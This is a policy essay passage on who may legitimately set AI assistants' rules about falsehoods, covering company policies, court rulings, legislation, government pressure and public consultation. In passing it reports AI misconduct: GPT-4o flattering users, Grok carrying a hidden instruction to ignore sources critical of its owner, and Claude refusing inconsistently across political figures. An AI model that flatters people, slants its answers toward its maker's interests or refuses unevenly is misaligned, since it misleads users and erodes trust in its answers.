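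Suppose the 2,000 harmful requests in the earlier example came from 20 accounts that sent 100 each. If the company banned each account after its tenth request, 200 harmful requests would get through and the bans would stop the other 1,800. That is as many as the filter stopped, with no wrongful refusals, provided the company bans the right accounts and their owners don't return. But if 2,000 people sent one request each, bans would stop none of the requests.

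A mistaken ban does far more damage to a user than a mistaken refusal, so bans need better evidence and a real appeal. To find patterns of misuse, the company also has to examine people's conversations, including those of users who have done nothing wrong. Bans are therefore best suited to organised campaigns, where evidence accumulates across posts that each do little harm.

Banning accounts is least suited to a single falsehood that does quick, permanent harm. The timing in Sunstein's framework matters most in these cases. A voter who reads on Monday night that Tuesday's election is on Wednesday will have missed it before anyone can ban the account.

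## Who has the legitimacy to set the rules

Somebody has to decide in advance whether an AI assistant will write false voting dates, inflated crowd figures, denials of massacres or spoofs of senators. AI companies make most of these decisions now, but legislatures, officials, members of the public, outside reviewers and users could each make some of them. A rule-maker is legitimate if the people bound by its rules have reason to accept even the rules they disagree with.

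### Six criteria

A legitimate rule-maker should publish its rules, give reasons for them and apply them consistently. It should also hear appeals, give the people affected a say, and accept limits on its power to favour itself. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that a system of secret rules, or of rules that officials ignore, is not law at all. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) and found that their view of the police and courts depended more on whether they thought the procedures were fair than on whether they got the result they wanted.

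A body can meet all six criteria and still write a bad rule. The criteria also do not specify who counts as affected. Anthropic's rule on misleading information binds the parade's organiser, but it also matters to the people who would read her post, many of whom have no contract with Anthropic.

### What companies can claim

OpenAI and Anthropic do well at publishing and explaining their rules, since both release usage policies and long behaviour documents that give reasons for many rules. They do less well on consistency. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote flyers against Donald Trump but none against Xi Jinping.

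OpenAI tells users that they can appeal if it makes a mistake in enforcing its policy, and that it "will work to make things right". Anthropic also accepts appeals against suspensions, and each company reviews its own decisions. Appeals matter most to users who have lost an account, since a user who is refused a single post will usually reword the request.

Users have little say in the rules. OpenAI announced its latest usage policies on October 21, 2026, a month before they took effect. Customers had time to adapt, but they had no vote on the policies.

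AI companies' claim to legitimacy is weakest on limiting their own self-interest. The OpenAI policy that forbids deceit also forbids customers to use the company's output to train competing models. OpenAI says this is because the new models could gain capabilities without the safeguards. That may be true, but the rule also protects its business. Anthropic's constitution says that the company's interests should get no special weight when Claude informs or advises people, though no outsider can enforce this.

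A company's owner can also have a personal interest in what counts as false. In February 2025, users found that xAI had instructed Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it. Users discovered the instruction only because Grok displayed its instructions when asked.

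### Editorial discretion

The companies' best legal argument comes from *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws restricting how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts, because their governors thought the platforms were silencing conservatives. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion for the Supreme Court compared a platform's choices to those of a newspaper editor or a parade organiser. The Court had held in 1995 that the private organisers of Boston's St Patrick's Day parade could exclude a gay group's contingent, because choosing who marches is a form of expression. By the same reasoning, a platform that selects and removes posts under its own standards creates an expressive product, and a state can't override those choices just because it wants a better balance of views.

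The Court sent both cases back without finally deciding whether either law was valid, because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. In June 2026 Mike Masnick reported on Techdirt that the Florida judge had refused to rule for either side without a trial, though the judge again treated content moderation as protected.

An assistant's maker seems to have at least as strong a claim as a platform, since it trains the model that writes the text. But in her concurrence, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human being has made an expressive choice if a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool works out what is hateful. For an assistant, the answer may vary from one refusal to the next. People at Anthropic wrote the rule against false voting dates, so Claude carries out a human decision when it refuses under that rule. But perhaps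 nobody there decided that Claude should decline to criticise the king of Thailand.

In August 2026, a judge in California declined to block a state law on addictive feeds for minors. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, the judge regarded a personalised feed as a "mirror" of the user's interests rather than speech. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticises the decision for protecting a company that blocks speech but not one that recommends it. If other courts apply that distinction to assistants, a company's refusals would be safer from regulation than answers tailored to the user.

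*Moody* helps explain why a government may not rewrite a company's rules, but it gives users no reason to accept those rules, because editorial discretion protects a newspaper with foolish standards as fully as one with careful ones.

### The market argument

Companies can also argue that users consent to their rules by staying. Someone who dislikes Claude's limits can switch to Grok, which wrote every post requested in the 2025 test by The Future of Free Speech. Competition gives companies a reason to reduce over-refusal.

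But users rarely learn what an assistant will refuse until it refuses them, and they may never notice what it leaves out. An employee has to use the assistant her employer bought. Customers don't always reward accuracy, either. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had caused the model to flatter people, and said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

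The argument for letting the market set the rules is weakest for people who aren't customers. Suppose an assistant attracts satisfied users by writing convincing fake news stories on request. The readers those users deceive can't put pressure on the company by cancelling a subscription, because they don't have one. A market can therefore settle how cautious an assistant should be when it writes a novel, but not how easily its users should be able to deceive other people.

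### Exceptions for governments

Free-speech doctrine reflects distrust of governments above all, yet Anthropic and OpenAI may both give governments looser terms than they give the public. Anthropic may sign contracts with certain government customers that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities". Anthropic itself judges whether the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate. OpenAI may grant approved partners case-by-case exceptions after reviewing the partner and its commitments, the proposed use and the safeguards. Its example is national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses, which require review and approval.

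Some exceptions for governments make sense, because an intelligence agency may need to analyse material that an ordinary user has no reason to handle. But a government can also want to spread falsehoods. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had used fake social media accounts during the pandemic to make people in the Philippines distrust China's Covid-19 vaccine. Anthropic's ordinary rules would forbid that campaign, and they also forbid identifying content for a government to censor.

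When Anthropic introduced government exceptions in 2024, it said its restrictions on disinformation campaigns and censorship would stay in place. The exception clause in its current policy doesn't include that promise. OpenAI's clause doesn't specify which restrictions the company could never waive, although government customers must follow separate principles on matters such as mass domestic surveillance.

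These arrangements do too little to inform the public or give those affected a say. A citizen can read the general policy but usually not the contract that changes it, and the people a state might deceive take no part in the negotiation. Each company could reduce the problem by publishing a list of rules that no customer can negotiate away, including the rule against deceiving the public.

### Whether the First Amendment protects what an assistant writes

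The power of American legislatures to replace company rules with their own depends partly on whether an assistant's output is protected speech. The first prominent ruling on that question came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her fourteen-year-old son, who had exchanged messages with it for months, took his own life. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's messages.

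Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but declined at that early stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech. She let claims about defective design and failure to warn go ahead. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

Defenders of protection start with the reader's rights. Barthold (2026) published *AI + 1A* while he was counsel at TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, and has since joined NetChoice, the trade association that brought the *Moody* case. He cites *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required Americans to ask the post office before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The addressees had a right to receive the material, even though the foreign senders' own rights were doubtful. He also relies on *Smith v. California*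 (1959), where the Court held that a state may not make a bookseller strictly liable for the contents of every book. A bookseller who fears liability stocks fewer books, so the public loses access to lawful ones. Barthold expects an AI company that fears liability to restrict its model in the same way.

His second argument is that a company exercises editorial control by choosing the training data, objectives and guardrails. He rejects Barrett's suggestion that a human must have made an expressive choice about the particular output.

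Others worry about what a government could do if AI output had no free-speech protection. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) warns of the government gaining "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people. EFF, a digital-rights group, fears that the government could ban chatbots that criticise it. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025), Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology gives the example of a rule that chatbots may recognise only two genders.

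Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, argue that speech requires an intention to communicate. Because a large general-purpose model calculates which words are likely to come next and intends nothing, they conclude that virtually none of its output is speech and that users have at most a weak right to receive it. They allow that a particular output may be protected if a developer directed the model to produce it. They also worry about the practical effects of wider protection, which could, for example, lead courts to treat a licensing system for new models as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens that is very hard to justify.

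Their account of intention has some force when an assistant invents a burglary conviction, because nobody meant to say it. It works less well for drafts. If the parade's organiser asks an assistant for a post and publishes it under her name, she is the speaker, even though the assistant wrote the first version. A law against generating the draft would restrict her speech in much the same way as a law against typing it.

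Dobson Santiago, in *The Listener's First Amendment*, agrees with Barthold about readers' rights but wants to limit them. He would protect the ideas and information that reach a user but let states regulate how a product works, for instance by requiring age checks. He admits that this distinction is fragile, because a chatbot's design often consists of what it says. A law forbidding assistants to say that Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory plainly regulates content, but a law requiring them to express uncertainty when their sources conflict is harder to classify.

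Free-speech protection would not make companies immune from liability. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government that calling something speech doesn't stop it from being a threat or incitement, and the same is true of libel and fraud. But AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* expects that protection would defeat most negligence claims against chatbot makers. For lawful falsehoods, the main effect would be to make *Alvarez* apply, so a legislature would have to show more than that the assistant's statement was false.

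Courts have not settled the dispute since *Garcia*. In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, a victim's widow says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. At the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy's September panel (2026), Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that some of what developers do is expressive but much of it isn't. Verfassungsblog (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment may cover some AI output but not all. Europeans have less need to settle who is speaking, because Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights expressly protects receiving information as well as imparting it.

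### The case for legislation, and an example of its limits

Legislators have a claim to set the rules that no company has, because voters chose them and can remove them. They debate in public, their laws bind every company equally, and courts can strike those laws down. Mei thinks American courts now strike laws down too readily. She argues that since the 1970s the Supreme Court has shifted from protecting the circulation of information to protecting editors' control over it, which leaves voters little power over the companies that run public debate.

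Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", the making of fake nude images of real people, shows both the strength of the democratic claim and its limits. Legislators passed it in May 2026 by 197 votes to one, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). xAI sued in July. Its objections included that the definition of an "intimate part" was so broad that it covered body parts people routinely show in public, according to Fortune (2026).

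In September, Judge Donovan Frank let Minnesota's AI nudification law stay in force because xAI had not shown that it would suffer immediate, irreparable harm. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) notes that he did not decide the First Amendment question. On October 2, the Eighth Circuit temporarily blocked the law, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

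The same appeals court had left Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes in force in February. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) explains that the legislator who challenged that law had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction. So we can't judge whether either law is constitutional from the large majority for one or the survival of the other.

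A fake nude injures an identifiable person, and legislators of different parties can agree that it is wrong. Political claims are different because incumbents have a stake in them. A 2019 Singapore law lets any government minister order someone to publish a correction of a statement that the minister considers false and against the public interest. The person must ask the minister to reconsider before appealing to a court. The government first used the law against an opposition politician who had questioned the investments of state-linked funds. The law provides for reasons and appeals, but it guards poorly against self-interest because a minister can rule on criticism of the government.

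### The federal order on "woke AI"

The US government has tried to shape what AI assistants say by restricting which ones it buys. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully, putting historical accuracy and objectivity first, and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

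The order's first principle resembles the honesty rules the companies wrote for themselves. The order also gives a fair example of falsehood in a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in images. But it calls diversity, equity and inclusion an ideological "dogma" and gives no example from the political right. The administration defines neutrality by listing its opponents' errors, which does not meet the standard it sets for models.

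The White House budget office issued detailed guidance in December 2025. It gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their procedures and told them to ask vendors for their acceptable use policies, model documentation and a way for users to report bad answers. These requirements are fairly mild, since companies can meet many of them with documents they already publish.

A March 2026 draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, the U.S. government's central purchasing agency, would have barred AI systems sold to the government from refusing requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies. Under such a clause, an agency that asked for a misleading press release could object if the assistant refused by citing its maker's rule on deception.

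Like any customer, a government may choose what it buys. The Supreme Court limited this power in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), which held that the government could not require American groups to adopt its view on prostitution as a condition of AIDS funding. The order applies only to federal purchases and states that the government should be hesitant to regulate models on the private market. But if a company finds it too expensive to train a separate model for the government, a purchasing rule will also change the answers everyone else gets.

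### Official pressure

Officials can also pressure companies without passing a law or signing a contract. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had pushed insurers to stop doing business with the group after a school shooting. She had allegedly told executives at Lloyd's of London that she would overlook unrelated violations if they helped. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this conduct, if the allegations were true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not threaten third parties with punishment in order to suppress the group's views.

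The same distinction applies to chatbot answers. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had reportedly ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested such answers might break the state's consumer protection law and demanded internal records. A ranking of presidents is largely a value judgment. A senator with no power to investigate could have made the same complaint as ordinary criticism, but a letter from a law enforcement official comes much closer to the conduct alleged in *Vullo*.

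A contract dispute can also lead to government pressure. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked these measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

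Users have less chance than companies of stopping government pressure over content. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people whose posts about Covid-19 and elections had been removed from social media blamed federal officials. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because they could not show that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had probably caused the removals or would cause more. A user whose assistant declines to discuss a subject would have even more trouble, since nobody can easily trace a refusal to a government request. Companies could help by publishing every official request to change their models' outputs.

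### Asking the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project tried another source of rules, the public. In an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, they asked about 1,000 American adults, chosen to reflect the population by age, sex, income and region, what principles an AI should follow. Participants voted on one another's statements and could add their own, casting 38,252 votes and contributing 1,127 statements in total. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution and trained a small model on it.

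About half of the ideas in the public version overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution at the time. The public version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality, and access for people with disabilities. The resulting model did as well as a comparison model on tests of language and mathematics, and showed less social bias. The exercise collected 38,252 votes, but Anthropic later added only one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used for Claude 3.

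In OpenAI's collective alignment project of August 2025, about 1,000 people in 19 countries read prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible replies to each and explained their choices. OpenAI had a model rank the same replies by the Model Spec. The two sets of rankings mostly agreed. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed amendments and adopted some of them. It declined to loosen its limits on political content tailored to particular groups, although participants had been more permissive.

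A 2026 successor, OpenAI's CoVal dataset, collects the criteria that members of the public think a good answer to a particular prompt should meet. Developers can grade models against these criteria, which lets the public's reasons influence training more directly than a general principle does.

These projects improve on a company's guess about what people want, but they only consult the public. The company picks the prompts, interprets the results and decides what to adopt. A thousand people are enough to estimate average opinion but too few to represent small minorities well, and minorities often have the most to lose from a rule about truth. People also agree most easily on general principles. Nearly everyone wants balanced information, but that gives an assistant little guidance on whether to write a one-sided post about the origin of Covid-19.

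Taiwan linked public consultation to a legislature that could act on it. In 2024 its digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen people and brought 447 of them together online to discuss deceptive advertising, including deepfakes of celebrities selling investments. That summer the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that imposed duties on advertising platforms. This approach gives people deceived by false content a say and keeps elected representatives responsible for the result. It suits fraud, which hardly anyone defends, better than disputes over history.

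### Human-rights standards and outside review

A company that wants standards it did not write can borrow them from human rights law. The United Nations endorsed its *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* in 2011. Under these principles, which are not legally binding, companies should avoid violating people's rights, check for the risks their business creates, and help provide a remedy when they cause harm. In 2018 David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, urged social media companies to base their content rules on human rights law, including the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

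Under the Covenant's test, Anthropic's rule against "misleading" information about events might fail on clarity, and would probably fail on necessity if the company enforced it against the parade's organiser. A rule against false voting dates would pass easily. The test helps separate falsehood rules that are clear and necessary from those that are not, and it gives users in different countries the same starting point.

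The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues in *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation* (2021) that human rights law is too open-ended to settle many hard cases, and that companies could use its language to make their own choices look principled. A company also doesn't have the duties of a state. It has to design a product, not maintain public order, and nobody expects a children's homework assistant to write everything a government must tolerate.

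An outside reviewer can at least take the final interpretation of the rules away from the company. Meta has agreed to follow the Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but the Board's policy recommendations are only advice. In February 2024 the Board considered a video edited to make Joe Biden appear to touch his adult granddaughter inappropriately. It agreed that Meta's rules allowed the video, because they covered only AI-made fakes that showed people saying things they hadn't said. But it called those rules incoherent and recommended labelling more altered media instead of deleting it. Meta announced wider labelling two months later.

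The Oversight Board had less influence on Meta's larger decision to end its fact-checking programme in the United States in January 2025. Meta did not consult the Board first, and the Board later criticised the changes as hasty. A reviewer that a company sets up and pays for can correct a rule the company is willing to change, but it can't stop the company from making decisions without consulting it.

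Such a body could not hear an appeal from every user who is refused, and users' conversations with assistants are private. It could still review refusals that users choose to submit, test models with its own prompts and publish its decisions. It would be most useful for finding unequal treatment, which no single user can see.

### Letting users and developers choose

If users set an assistant's limits, they are bound by rules they chose themselves. A novelist could tell the assistant never to interrupt a story with corrections, and a journalist could tell it to question every figure in a draft. Users already have some of this freedom, because OpenAI treats honesty as a default that an explicit instruction can override.

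The political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford proposed a related idea, called middleware, for social media in 2020. Users would choose an outside organisation, such as a newspaper or a university, to filter and rank what a platform shows them. Middleware for AI assistants would let one user rely on a scientific academy's checks of health claims and another on a church's. It would reduce any single company's power to decide what counts as true, but people could also choose a filter that confirms everything they already believe. Many people never change a setting, so whoever sets the default would still have a lot of influence.

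Letting users set the rules works for falsehoods that affect only them. The organiser can consent to an assistant that doesn't check her crowd figures, but not on behalf of the voters who would receive a wrong election date.

A business that builds a product on a model has a weaker claim to set the rules than the user does. A school has good reasons to make its assistant stricter, and a humour site has good reasons to make its own looser. But the business's instructions bind customers who may never see them. OpenAI's example assistant "Fred" can deny knowing which model it runs on because a developer told it to. Users might accept that rule if the developer disclosed it, but its purpose is to keep information from them.

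### Dividing the rules

No candidate meets all six criteria, and each does worst on the subjects where it has the most to gain from a falsehood or from suppressing a truth. This suggests having different candidates set the rules for different subjects.

| Rule-maker | Falsehood rules it could set | Falsehood rules it should not set alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | How accurate the assistant's own answers must be; when to warn or correct | Rules about the company, its owners or its rivals |
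| Legislatures, with courts | Voting dates, fraud, libel, impersonation of officials | What is true in politics, history or science |
| Ministers, regulators and other officials | Publishing reliable records that assistants can check | Whether criticism of the government is false |
| Public panels | Defaults on matters such as balance and tone | Whether a minority's unpopular claim may appear |
| Independent reviewers | Whether a company applies its rules equally | The content of every rule |
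| Users | Fiction, persuasive exercises, harmless boasts in their own name | Falsehoods that could seriously harm other people |
| Businesses using a model | Stricter or looser limits that suit a disclosed purpose | Hidden instructions to deceive their customers |

Voting dates are the easiest case. A legislature can prohibit knowingly giving false dates, an election office can publish the correct ones, and companies can make their assistants check the published dates. Each can verify what the others do.

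Health claims are harder because false ones can hurt people and official advice can be wrong. A legislature can ban false claims by people selling a product. For other health claims, a company could let outside medical reviewers test its rule and publish their disagreements. The rule would have to distinguish a leaflet telling patients to give up chemotherapy from one that disputes a health agency's view of how a virus spreads. If the agency had the final say on the second leaflet, it would be protecting its own advice from correction.

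The parade post does too little harm to need any of this machinery. A company may still decline to write it as a matter of editorial taste, but would struggle to explain to the organiser why a government customer can negotiate an exception and she can't.
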